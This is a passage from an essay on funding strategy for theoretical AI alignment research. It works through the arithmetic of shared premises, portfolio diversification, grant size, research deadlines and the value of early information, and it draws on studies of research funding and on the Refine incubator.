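None of these models is reliable enough for a funder to use in deciding how many people to put on each project. In a research summary also titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the key assumptions in Kitcher's model and a related one, the models' behaviour changed qualitatively. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) criticise Weisberg and Muldoon's own model in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, arguing that it does not show that scientists have a reason to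 divide their labour at all. The general point about diminishing returns seems safe, but nobody knows *k* for agent foundations, or even which of Kitcher's two curves the field follows.

### Twenty bets on one premise

The 46% chance from twenty programmes depends on their being independent. Suppose that all twenty rest on a shared premise, meaning an assumption without which none of them can succeed. It might be that trained networks represent the world in concepts that people can recognise. If the premise has a probability *s* of being true, and each programme then succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is

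$$s\left[1-(1-q)^n\right].$$

Let the premise be 20% likely and let each programme succeed 15% of the time if it is true. Each programme still has a 3% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still 0.6. But the chance of at least one success is now

$$0.2\times(1-0.85^{20})=19\%.$$

A funder who scored the twenty proposals one at a time would not see how this set differs from the independent one. In this set, the successes are clustered. Four times out of five no project succeeds, and the rest of the time three succeed on average, although one would have been enough.

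Five of these bets give an 11% chance of success, so the last fifteen add only 8 percentage points for three-quarters of the money. No number of bets can raise the chance above 20%. If each bet costs $1 million and a solution is worth $100 million, the funder should now stop at 7 bets instead of 37.

Spreading the same twenty bets across more premises recovers most of the loss. In the table, the premises are independent, each is 20% likely to be true, and every bet still has a 3% chance of success.

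| Separate premises | Bets on each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19% |
| 2 | 10 | 30% |
| 4 | 5 | 38% |
| 20 | 1 | 46% |

A funder can get most of the benefit of spreading money across projects by backing projects that rest on four different premises. This is encouraging because a field is much more likely to contain four different premises than twenty.

By the same arithmetic, adding a sixth bet to five on the same premise raises the chance of at least one success by roughly 1.3 percentage points. An unrelated programme would add as much with only a 1.5% chance of success, half that of the sixth bet. After ten bets on the premise, an unrelated programme would need only a 0.7% chance. Choosing the unrelated programme creates a fairness problem, which Buzzacchi discusses, because the funder may be rejecting a team that reviewers rated higher. That team could reasonably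 feel cheated, but a funder who always takes the highest scores may end up with many versions of the idea reviewers like best.

A shared premise is less of a drawback in two situations. The first is when the problem needs more than one success. If it needs two, the twenty bets on a single premise have a 16% chance of supplying them, compared with 12% for twenty independent bets, because results that have to fit together are more likely to arrive together if they depend on the same premise.

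The second is when the funder can learn from failure. If five bets on the same premise have all clearly failed, the probability of the premise falls from 20% to 10%, and a sixth bet has a 1.5% chance of success instead of 3%. If one of the five succeeds, the premise must be true, and the chance of each of the others rises to 15%. When programmes are independent, the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. This is a reason to start with a few bets on a premise and wait before adding more. Scherer's calculations suggest the same when completed projects improve the prospects of later ones. But the funder has to be able to tell when a programme has failed, and learns less from a theory programme that is still going after five years with no result and no refutation.

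### Looking for shared premises

A funder can begin by listing what would have to be true for each programme to matter, then supposing each assumption is false in turn and counting how many programmes would still matter. Programmes that use quite different mathematics can depend on the same assumption. For example, ARC's search for formal explanations and Wentworth's natural abstractions both probably need the inside of a trained network to have enough structure for a useful description to exist. If large networks mostly lack that structure, both programmes are likely to fail.

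When projects share a premise, the easiest one to find is often the type of AI their researchers expect. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI, so funding the five papers they reviewed through separate grants would have done little to spread the risk.

Programmes can also depend on the same threat model, the researchers' account of how AI would cause harm. Researchers who worry that a model will conceal its goals will look for ways to detect them. If the real danger is instead that an obedient AI does terrible things for the person who controls it, every programme for detecting hidden goals loses much of its value at once.

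Projects' outcomes can also be linked through the people who work on them. Buzzacchi expects projects that share methods, facilities or a scientific community to succeed and fail together more often, and suggests that geographic and cultural closeness may have a similar effect. Researchers with the same mentor tend to see the problem the same way. Even strangers may choose the same approach, because many of the possible strategies for a scientific problem are public knowledge, as *The simple economics of research portfolios* notes. Problems particular to one team, such as a founder leaving, are more likely to be independent across projects.

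A funder should also count itself among the risks its programmes share. If one grant officer chose them all, they all reflect what that officer finds plausible, and adding more funders doesn't fix this if they rely on the same few advisers. The programmes may also all end at once if the funder runs out of money or loses interest.

These quantities are hard to estimate, and a funder may not know whether two programmes share a premise. A funder who thinks the twenty programmes are equally likely to be independent or to all rest on the one 20% premise should expect a 32% chance of success. This uncertainty is worth including in the calculation, because the usual method of adding up grants one by one treats the programmes as independent and gives 46%.

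Every theoretical alignment programme depends on the theory being ready before it is needed and on the companies building AI using it. If there is a 50% chance that both will happen, a collection of theoretical programmes has at most a 50% chance of helping, however varied it is. A funder who wants protection against that risk has to fund something besides theory too.

### Refine

Even a funder who wants variety may struggle to find it. From August to October 2022, Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran an incubator for alignment researchers called Refine, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Refine's organiser thought the field had too few approaches, partly because newcomers learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions, so the programme had no specialist supervisors. Five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and the nature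 of the alignment problem, then ten weeks producing ideas, getting feedback from a generalist mentor and writing up the results.

Refine aimed to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", but Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

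The organiser put some of the blame on recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) and rationalists (an overlapping online community interested in clear reasoning). The applicants were alike in many ways, and the programme was never likely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. None of the five participants was British or American, so a funder who judged diversity by nationality would have thought the group diverse. The organiser also thought that Refine should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas and cope with independent research, and that the teaching should have started with a survey of existing work and a search for weaknesses in it.

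Refine was a single programme with five participants, evaluated a few weeks after it ended, and a new agenda may take years to develop. The participants also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Its results are therefore weak evidence that radically different agendas can't be produced on purpose, but better evidence that asking for variety does not produce it, even when variety is the organiser's main goal. A funder who issues an open call in the usual places and receives twenty proposals should probably assume that they rest on far fewer than twenty distinct premises.

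Conjecture planned no second cohort. The organiser had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new research directions, because it left the hard question of what would actually solve alignment to someone else. He preferred to work on that question directly. Portfolio reasoning can't answer this objection because it assumes there are enough promising projects to fund. If a field has only four good ideas, dividing its budget into twenty grants won't produce sixteen more.

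### Whether bets are getting cheaper

If each attempt costs less, a funder can afford more of them, and venture capital offers some evidence of how investors respond. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so new internet companies no longer had to buy expensive hardware. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation*, compared American venture investments from 2001 to 2005 with those from 2006 to 2010, both in industries that benefited from the new service and in those that did not. In the industries where starting up had become cheaper, investors backed younger and less experienced founders. They also put less money into each company and were much less likely to invest in it again, an approach venture capitalists call "spray and pray".

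The explanation depends on what investors learn from the first investment. Imagine a company that needs some money to build a trial product and then $8 million to launch it, with a $40 million payoff if the launch succeeds. The trial has a 10% chance of going well. The launch has a 50% chance of success after a good trial and a 2% chance after a bad one. Launching after a good trial therefore earns $12 million on average, after subtracting the launch cost. Launching after a bad trial loses $7.2 million on average, so the investor should walk away. With that option, the trial is worth 10% of $12 million, or $1.2 million. If the trial costs $2 million, nobody will fund the company, but if it costs $500,000, somebody should.

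Now suppose that the trial reveals nothing. The launch has a 6.8% chance of success whatever the trial shows, so it returns $2.7 million on average for $8 million spent. No investor should pay for the launch, even if the trial is free. Cheap first steps help only when they are also informative. *Cost of experimentation and the evolution of venture capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018), the published version of the research, reports that the change favoured innovations whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, whose early experiments cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share.

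Venture capital's "spray and pray" approach is an awkward precedent for alignment theory, which is cheap to fund but slow to show whether it is working. The larger grant that Open Philanthropy considered for MIRI in 2016 worked out at between $250,000 and $375,000 per researcher per year, and a foundation could afford twenty such bets. But venture investors made more bets because they could abandon most of them early, on good evidence, and theory rarely supplies that evidence. Alignment funders who copied the number of bets without the evidence could do very little selection among them.

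Funding more projects also tends to lower their average quality because, as Buzzacchi notes, research funders face a limited supply of good ones. Another problem is duplication, which Scherer illustrated by simulating a dartboard with 100 squares, each worth a different amount, where a second dart in the same square earns nothing. When each throw cost $8,000, 20 throws did better than 40. When each cost $4,000 or less, it was worth continuing to at least 100 throws, although about 36 of every 100 landed on squares that had already been hit. The darts were aimed at random, and more would be wasted if the thrower favoured one part of the board.

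AI systems that do part of a theorist's work could cut the price of an attempt much further than cloud computing cut the price of a start-up. The gain for a portfolio would be smaller than the fall in price, because a thousand attempts by copies of one model all share the same training and will tend to overlook the same things. In the formula, increasing the number of attempts doesn't raise the ceiling set by the shared premise. Using several models might help, though less if their developers trained them on similar data.

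Somebody also has to check the results. If working out an idea takes $300,000 of a researcher's time and judging it takes $30,000 of an expert's, a budget of $6.6 million pays for 20 attempts. If AI cuts the cost of working out an idea a hundredfold, to $3,000, the same budget pays for 200. That is only ten times as many, because checking now takes 91% of the budget instead of 9%.

The checking also becomes harder to trust. If one write-up in a thousand contains a real advance, and experts wrongly approve 2% of the rest, they will approve about 20 bad write-ups for every good one. Researchers can avoid some of these errors by writing proofs in a formal language that a computer can verify. This shows whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether it matters for making an AI system safe. For example, a mechanical check of MIRI's work on self-verifying software would not have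 resolved the disagreement among Open Philanthropy's advisers about its relevance.

Cheaper theoretical work would probably make expert judgement the scarce resource, at least on questions of relevance. A funder would then do better to pay for more qualified readers than for more attempts. If the available experts can judge 50 write-ups a year, a fifty-first adds nothing that year, even if it costs nothing to produce.

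## Deciding when to concentrate money on fewer projects

The case for many bets treated the size of each bet as fixed. A funder can also choose how much to give each programme, and a grant that is too small may achieve almost nothing. Suppose a funder has ten units of money, and a programme has a 1% chance of success with one unit, 12% with five and 20% with ten. If the programmes are independent, the options compare like this:

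| How the funder spends ten units | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Ten programmes with one unit each | 9.6% |
| One programme with five units, five with one each | 16.3% |
| Two programmes with five units each | 22.6% |
| One programme with ten units | 20% |

Ten small bets do worst because of the assumption that giving a project five times the money makes it twelve times as likely to succeed, which economists call increasing returns. Returns then diminish, since doubling the money again raises the chance of success by only two-thirds.

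The ranking depends heavily on these assumptions. If one unit bought a 2.6% chance instead of 1%, ten small bets would rank first at 23.2%. The single large bet would rank first if ten units bought a 23% chance instead of 20%, or if both medium bets rested on a shared premise that was only 30% likely to be true, which would lower their combined chance to 19.2%. No reviewer can tell a 1% research proposal from a 2.6% one, so before concentrating money, a funder needs a more general reason to think that small programmes are close to hopeless.

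### Minimum scale

One possible reason to concentrate money is that research needs a minimum number of people. Someone working alone has nobody to find the hole in a proof or point out that an idea has been tried. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled research groups on the assumption that quality depends heavily on how members interact, not just on their average ability. They concluded that small groups should try to reach a critical mass, but that a discipline does better by supporting medium-sized groups than large ones.

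The critical mass for theory seems to be small. *Academic research groups* (2015) uses results from the Research Assessment Exercise, a national grading of British university research, to estimate the group size beyond which extra members add less to quality. The estimate is four people or fewer for pure mathematics, which is probably the closest discipline in the study to alignment theory. The smallest mathematics group in the data had four members, so the data can't show whether one person does much worse than three. The paper also rejects the idea of a threshold below which good research is impossible.

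How much this matters depends on how many researchers the money pays for. At the $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher per year that Open Philanthropy considered paying for MIRI's expansion, a team of four costs $1 million to $1.5 million a year. Grants of $1.5 million and $7.5 million a year both exceed the minimum, so a funder choosing between them should not expect an increase from 1% to 12%. That increase is more believable if the choice is between $300,000 for one isolated person and $1.5 million for a team.

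Increasing returns can also arise if a theory is worthless until someone finishes it. Suppose a theory takes 40 researcher-years to complete, and a field has 20 theorists and four years. Two teams of ten can both finish, but five teams of four would each put in only 16 researcher-years, and none would finish. This assumes that ten people can do in four years what four people do in ten, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one step often has to wait for another. It also assumes that unfinished work is lost. If the five teams publish what they have and there is still time after the four years, someone else may be able to complete one of the theories.

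### A disagreement about diversity in AI safety

One argument for variety in AI safety research comes from the study of complex systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from any one of their many interacting parts. Its proponents accept that an individual researcher should often specialise in the approach with the highest expected value. But they think a whole field should not do this, because the field fails if its one approach fails. They compare it to an investor putting all their money into one asset. As an example, they say safety researchers spent a very large share of their effort on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does) while the wider field was concentrating on deep learning. They also say a varied field can make progress without first settling every argument about what advanced AI will be like.

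A researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, replied that the comparison with finance is wrong, because people trying to prevent a catastrophe should want the largest expected reduction in risk, not the least variance. In the researcher's view, the choice should depend mainly on what each person is comparatively good at and how much each extra person adds to a line of work. The researcher expected returns to increase at first, because doing research completely alone is very hard, and then to diminish, but did not know where that would happen in a field as small as AI safety. If alignment work reduces risk only once it is fully mature, it might even be best to put everything into work on the kind of AI most likely to become generally capable. The researcher still agreed, on balance, that variety is probably worth having because of what the field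 learns from it.

The reply is right about finance, for the same reasons Buzzacchi's analysis of research grants gives. But the reinforcement learning example doesn't depend on the analogy. In that example, many projects share a premise about what advanced AI would look like, which is a problem even for a funder who doesn't mind variance.

Comparative advantage does not clearly favor concentration. It is a reason not to pay people to leave work they are good at for the sake of variety. If a theorist has a 3% chance of success with her own idea and a 1% chance with a neglected one, the neglected idea would have to add three times as much value per success before she should switch. But theorists are good at different things, so a funder who backs each of them in what they do best may still end up with a varied portfolio.

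### Scarce people and standout bets

Every grant takes up researchers' and reviewers' time, and the burden is proportionally greatest for small grants because much of that time is the same whatever the size of the award. A survey cited in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers spend an average of 116 hours on each proposal to America's National Science Foundation. If one proposal in five succeeds, applicants together spend 580 hours for every award. That is almost a third of the working time funded by a grant that pays one person for a year of 1,800 hours, but only about 2% of the time funded by one that pays five people for three years. An alignment funder can ask for much shorter proposals, but somebody qualified still has to read them.

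Concentrating money can also waste scarce expertise. Biologists have long complained that large grants turn leading scientists into managers who spend nearly all their time on administration and fundraising. If only five people in a field can judge whether an approach to agent foundations makes sense, giving one of them a staff of thirty might leave only four with time to do so.

One programme may also be much better than the rest. Suppose a funder with the same ten units of money has a leading programme that is 50% better than its rivals, with an 18% chance of success at five units and 30% at ten. Giving it everything yields a 30% chance of success, while splitting the money equally with an ordinary programme yields 27.8%. Concentrating is the better choice once the leader is about 27% better than its rival, which at five units is roughly the difference between a 12% and a 15% chance.

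Reviewers probably can't detect a difference that small. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an analysis of 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in which better review scores were associated with more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that nearly all the predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Among the next 18%, where the funding cutoff usually falls, the scores predicted almost nothing. Some of the agreement about the top 2% may reflect fame, since well-known researchers tend to attract both good scores and citations. Still, this suggests a mixed policy of giving plenty of money to a programme that qualified judges independently agree is exceptional, and not trying too hard to rank the others. The Volkswagen Foundation has piloted something similar, in which reviewers reject weak proposals, fund the few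 they all consider outstanding, and leave the rest to a lottery.

Researchers seem to differ enormously in what they can do with money. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Professors who would give up a lot presumably expect to use the money or time well, so the answers indicate how productive they believe they are. After adjustment for field and other characteristics, researchers at the 90th percentile believed they were roughly 30 times as productive as those at the 10th.

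Bertolotti and colleagues used their model to find the division of funding and duties that would maximise output. It left funding about as unequal as before, which does not support giving a few people most of the money. Output rose by around 140% to 160%, mainly because the money went to different people, but the professors' observable characteristics did little to predict who had too much or too little. The researchers acknowledge that these gains are probably upper limits, because they are estimated from hypothetical choices and the professors' opinions of themselves. Such opinions would be an especially poor guide in alignment theory, where nearly everyone who founds a programme thinks it is the one that matters.

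### What studies of grant size have found

Larger research grants mostly don't produce more per dollar, which suggests that increasing returns are uncommon in research. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 in detail. Nineteen of the studies compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants were associated with worse performance, no visible difference, or stagnant or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better results, but did not test whether returns eventually diminished.

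The funding level at which returns diminish varies widely. Among 2,938 grants from the NIH's institute for general medical sciences, funding above about $250,000 to $300,000 per laboratory brought only modest improvements, and output fell above about $750,000. For basic research funded by the NIH's mental health institute, returns began to diminish only above about $4.5 million. Figures like these can't be applied to a theory group with no laboratory.

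The review's findings also fit the ten-unit example, in which returns increase and then diminish. It found that grants can be too small as well as too large, though it suggested that reaching critical mass may not cost much. Most of the evidence comes from North America and from biomedical research, and hardly any is experimental. Agencies may give the largest grants to established researchers whose best work is behind them, which would make large grants look worse than they are.

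*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) is the most relevant of the reviewed studies to hits, because it covers Canadian researchers' most cited article and their number of highly cited articles, as well as their total output. Impact generally rose more slowly than funding, so researchers with large grants had less impact per dollar.

*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) seems to offer even stronger evidence for small grants. It covers 182,810 grants in life science and medicine, and measures new ideas by counting "emerging keywords" in the researchers' papers, which are subject terms whose use was growing unusually fast at the time. Researchers with larger grants generally produced more of these keywords. But grants of less than 5 million yen per project (very roughly $50,000) produced the most per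 yen, both of emerging keywords overall and of the few that later became widely used.

There are two problems with applying this to alignment. The Japanese grants do not pay the lead researcher's salary, so a small grant supplements a job that a university already funds. An independent alignment theorist may have to live on the grant, and $50,000 would then pay for a few months' work. Ohniwa and colleagues also counted only the lead researcher's papers. Larger grants tend to support more people, so this method misses more of the work they fund.

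### Why citations are a weak guide to breakthroughs

Nearly all of these studies measure success by papers, citations or something close to them, which is a serious limitation for a funder hoping for one theoretical breakthrough. A thousand useful papers may get more citations than one solution to the alignment problem. Novel work also tends to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to attract citations, so a study that follows a grant for four or six years may miss the result that justified it. Alignment theorists often publish on forums instead of in journals. And if Wentworth is right about the streetlight effect, citation counts among alignment researchers would mainly reflect which problems are easiest to work on.

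Researchers have tried to build better measures, but these have had problems. The best known is the disruption index, which scores a paper highly if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, on the theory that a breakthrough makes its predecessors unnecessary. An influential 2019 study used the index to argue that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas, which seems to support funding many small theory groups.

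The finding that smaller teams are more disruptive may be an artefact of how disruption is scored. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) point out that larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite something on that list, which lowers the earlier paper's score even if it is no less original. When they removed references at random until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the relationship reversed, and larger teams scored higher. They then built a measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. This measure better identified work that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours, and it also gave larger teams higher scores.

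This new preprint shows how much can depend on the choice of measure, since correcting for the length of reference lists turned a famous argument for small teams into an argument for large ones. But it studies team size, not grant size, and it doesn't show that giving a theorist more colleagues would make a breakthrough more likely, because good ideas may attract collaborators.

Measures of originality also conflict. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that, across about 41 million papers, those that combine knowledge in more novel ways tend to be less disruptive. A funder who rewarded novelty would pick different papers from one who rewarded disruption. Some of this conflict could come from the same flaw in the disruption index, because revision often makes papers more novel by adding references.

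The best remaining argument for large grants is that some breakthroughs may be expensive, which doesn't rely on citations. *Science policies*, written from the perspective of evolutionary biologists, accepts this argument but rejects the idea that outstanding researchers will do proportionately better with more money. The argument obviously holds for research that needs a particle accelerator, but less obviously for alignment theory, where the main cost is salaries and the estimated critical mass in the nearest discipline is four people or fewer.

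### When results can arrive too late

An alignment theory is worth most if it is ready before people need it to control a dangerous AI system. This deadline reduces the value of every programme, especially slow ones.

Suppose the funder has enough money for any one of three plans. It could support two slow programmes, each of which takes 15 years and has a 20% chance of success. It could put both teams on one of those programmes, so that it takes 10 years but still has a 20% chance. Or it could support two quick programmes, each of which takes five years and has an 8% chance. If the deadline has a constant chance *h* of arriving each year, a result that takes *t* years arrives in time with probability

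$$(1-h)^t.$$

The table gives the chance that each plan produces at least one success before the deadline. If the deadline has a 15% chance of arriving each year, it will more likely than not arrive within five years. At 3%, there is about an even chance that it is more than 22 years away.

| Plan | 15% chance of the deadline each year | 3% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Two slow programmes | 3.1% | 22.8% |
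| One slow programme with both teams | 3.9% | 14.7% |
| Two quick programmes | 6.8% | 13.2% |

The order reverses completely. Someone who expects the deadline soon should choose quick programmes and would rather combine the slow teams than keep them apart, while someone who expects it later should fund both slow programmes separately. Informed people's views about AI differ at least this much, so two funders could agree about the quality of every programme and still disagree about which to support.

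Combining the teams helps only because the example assumes that doubling the staff saves five years. If it saved just one year, the merged programme would have a 2.1% chance of succeeding within the shorter deadline, and keeping the teams apart would be better even for a funder facing that deadline.

The table also makes the strong assumption that a late result is worthless. If the first dangerous systems do limited damage, people will still want a theory for the systems that come after them. With a 15% annual chance of the deadline, late results would have to keep only about 15% of their value for the two slow programmes to match the two quick ones. If they kept half their value, the slow programmes would be worth nearly twice as much. Even for a funder who expects dangerous AI soon, the case for abandoning slow work therefore depends on whether a theory that arrives afterwards could still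 be useful.

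## Valuing what further research could reveal

A funder can usually pay for a year or two of a programme, see what the team has learned and then decide whether to continue. The option-value argument against stopping relies on this, but the value of another year's findings depends on what the funder would do with them.

### When news is worth paying for

The value of information is the expected gain from making a better decision after learning something. To calculate it, a funder first finds the decision with the best average result given what it already knows. It then finds the best decision for each thing it might learn and averages the results, weighted by how likely each finding is. The value of the information is the second average minus the first. If the best decision is the same whatever the funder learns, the value is zero.

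Suppose a theoretical programme has a first stage that costs $0.3 million and a second that costs $3 million. Success is worth $100 million and needs both stages. One programme in ten is promising, with a 20% chance of success, and the rest have a 1% chance. Nobody can tell them apart at the start, so the overall chance of success is 2.9%. In millions of dollars, a funder who commits to both stages can expect

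$$0.029\times 100-3.3=-0.4.$$

Now suppose that the first stage reveals which kind of programme it is. The second stage of a promising programme gains $17 million on average (20% of $100 million, less $3 million), while the second stage of an unpromising one loses $2 million. The funder pays only for the promising ones, so the programme is worth

$$0.1\times 17-0.3=1.4.$$

The $1.8 million improvement comes entirely from the nine in ten cases where the funder stops and avoids a $2 million loss. An abandonment option is the right to stop after an early stage and save the cost of the later ones. It is one source of option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when new information may arrive before the funder has to decide.

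No first stage in alignment theory is likely to be that revealing. Suppose instead that it gives a noisy signal, which is positive for 60% of promising programmes and also, as a false alarm, for 20% of unpromising ones. After a positive signal the chance of success is 5.75%, so the second stage is worth paying for. After a negative one it is 2%, and the second stage isn't. The programme is then worth

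$$0.1\times 0.6\times 17-0.9\times 0.2\times 2-0.3=0.36.$$

| What the first stage shows | Average result |
|---|---|
| Exactly which kind of programme it is | Gain of $1.4 million |
| A noisy signal with 20% false alarms | Gain of $0.36 million |
| A noisy signal with 40% false alarms | Zero |
| Nothing, and the funder stops | Loss of $0.3 million |
| Nothing, and the funder continues | Loss of $0.4 million |

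If the first stage would reveal nothing about whether the programme is promising, the option is worth nothing and the programme should not start. Mistakenly approving an unpromising programme is a particular risk when reviewers know the team, and here a 40% approval rate for unpromising programmes would eliminate the whole gain.

The option is also worth nothing to a funder who will continue whatever the first stage shows, because that funder is in the same position as one who committed to both stages at the start. Option value of this kind is therefore as much a reason for early tests and termination as for patience. A hard kill criterion can even capture all of it, since a rule that ends funding after a negative signal would earn the full $0.36 million in the example. Leaving the decision open earns more only if the funder might learn something relevant that the rule doesn't cover, such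 as a result from another team.

The same arithmetic applies when a team asks for one more year. After a negative signal, the chance that the programme is promising falls from 10% to about 5%. Suppose the team then asks for another $0.3 million to test the idea in a different way. If the new test is as noisy as the first and independent of it, the result is worth only about $0.16 million, so the funder should refuse. If the test would settle the question, the result is worth about $0.9 million and the funder should pay. The team therefore has a much stronger case for more time when it can say what the extra work would settle.

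### When the prize is large

People who oppose stopping often think that a working theory would be enormously valuable. A higher value for success strengthens the case for funding but can reduce the value of information. If success were worth $200 million in the example, the funder would pay for the second stage even without further information, because a 2.9% chance of success would be worth $5.8 million. Learning which kind of programme it was would add only $0.9 million, compared with $1.7 million before. If success were worth more than $300 million, even a 1% chance would be worth more than the second stage costs. The funder would then continue whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing.

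Someone with such a high estimate has a case for funding the programme, but it depends on the size of the potential payoff. The information argument adds to that case only if money is limited and could go to a better programme instead, because the findings might then change where the money goes.

Information can still be valuable when the potential payoff is very large, if the project is also expensive. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) give the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, an average loss of $1 million. An experiment that showed whether the chance was 10% or zero would be worth up to $8.9 million. If the experiment cost $5.5 million, the second stage could cost up to $45 million and the plan would still break even.

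Early tests matter more when first impressions are poor predictors of success. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe internal data from a large, successful venture capital firm, where the partners' scores at the time of investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the companies' eventual performance. Grant officers choosing between theories are unlikely to predict success any better.

### Projects that are expected to lose money

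An oil company that expects to lose money by drilling in a field may still be right to pay for a seismic test there. The test has no effect on the oil, but it lets the company drill only if the result is good. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out how far this reasoning can justify funding research that looks unprofitable.

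In their main model, a project pays off only if someone completes every stage. The funder pays as the work proceeds and can stop at any time. Each stage reveals a little more about the final benefit, so the funder's estimate moves up or down while its uncertainty shrinks. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain it is, falls in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should then continue as long as

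$$E[\,Y\mid Y\ge \mu\,]\ge C.$$

Here *C* is the expected cost of finishing, *μ* is the current estimate of the benefit, and *Y* is a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, the same as the estimate's. The left-hand side is the average of *Y* over the cases where it is at least *μ*. Without uncertainty, the rule is to continue if the benefit exceeds the remaining cost. With more uncertainty, the funder can accept a lower estimate. If finishing the project would cost $1 million, the cutoffs are as follows.

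| Uncertainty about the benefit (*σ*) | Lowest estimate at which to continue |
|---|---|
| None | $1 million |
| $0.5 million | $0.79 million |
| $1 million | $0.30 million |
| $1.25 million | About zero |
| $2 million | −$1.04 million |

The estimate can be negative because it assumes the funder will finish the project and use the result, however bad it is. A new technology might turn out worse than the one it was meant to replace, but then nobody would use it. The funder can therefore take a chance on the good outcomes and lose only what it spends before stopping.

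This is probably the best formal support for funding a programme that most reviewers expect to fail. But a project funded at a negative estimate needs good news to continue, because the cutoff rises towards zero as the team spends money and the uncertainty shrinks. Suppose the funder's estimate is −$0.8 million when finishing would cost $1 million and *σ* is $2 million. That is above the cutoff, so the funder should pay. If the estimate hasn't changed after the team has spent about $230,000, the funder should stop, even though the project is going as expected.

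The rule also includes only uncertainty that the research can resolve, since Roberts and Weitzman show that any other uncertainty has no effect on the decision. Much of the uncertainty about alignment theory is the kind that research can't resolve. More work on a theorem may show whether it is true, but not whether AI companies will use it or whether dangerous systems will arrive first. Suppose *σ* is $2 million in total but only $1 million when the funder excludes what the research can't resolve. Using the smaller figure raises the cutoff from −$1.04 million to $0.30 million, so the funder would stop a project that falls between those cutoffs instead of continuing it.

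The timing of new information also matters. In aircraft development, wind-tunnel tests on small models remove a lot of uncertainty for little money. When a long project begins with tests like these, the funder can start with a very weak standard for continuing and tighten it later. If information arrives evenly or mostly near the end, the estimated value of a project far from completion has to cover nearly all of its remaining cost. Theoretical alignment research is often closer to this second case.

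The model leaves out sudden breakthroughs because it assumes that a small amount of work changes the funder's beliefs only slightly. But a theory programme may produce nothing for years and then a proof. Modelling this requires a different calculation, in which the funder's confidence falls during the years without results.

### Choosing the most informative task

The team usually decides what to work on first, which partly determines how much a funder learns from the first stage. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to start with the easy parts of a project, the mistake in Astro Teller's example of the monkey and the pedestal. He often had to throw that work away when he reached the hard part. His essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with the tasks that give the most information per unit of time.

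The most informative task is not always the hardest. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a project succeeds only if two tasks both succeed. The first takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and the second takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the long task saves 0.2 hours on average, because there is a 10% chance that it fails and makes the short one unnecessary. Starting with the short task saves an average of 4.2 hours, or 35% of 12. If the tasks took months instead of hours, starting with the short one would save an average of four more months of a team's salaries.

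With many tasks, comparing every possible order takes too long. Steinhardt suggests ranking them by how quickly they are likely to reveal a failure. If a task takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure is equally likely to become apparent at any moment while it lasts, the failure rate is

$$-\frac{\ln p}{T}.$$

Two methods for deciding which research task to start with sometimes disagree, because one of them assumes that a failure appears only at the end of a task. By that method, a researcher choosing between a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance should start with the half-hour task. By the other method, the researcher should start with the four-hour task.

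Teams can often learn whether a task is feasible without completing it. For theoretical work, Steinhardt recommends looking for counterexamples, trying simplified versions of the problem and running simulations before attempting a proof. A counterexample can also rule out a whole method of proof, because a method that would work equally well for a false claim must be faulty.

The imaginary team with its theorem due in June 2029 could spend the first year building general machinery for the proof, which would look much the same whether or not the theorem was true. Or it could spend the first month running its test for goals on thousands of tiny networks whose behaviour it already understands. A single wrong answer would disprove the theorem as stated. If the test gave no wrong answers, the theorem would be more likely to be true, though the tiny networks might not include the cases that matter.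 In the example of the $3 million second stage, this choice could decide whether the programme was worth starting, because a first stage spent on machinery might reveal nothing.

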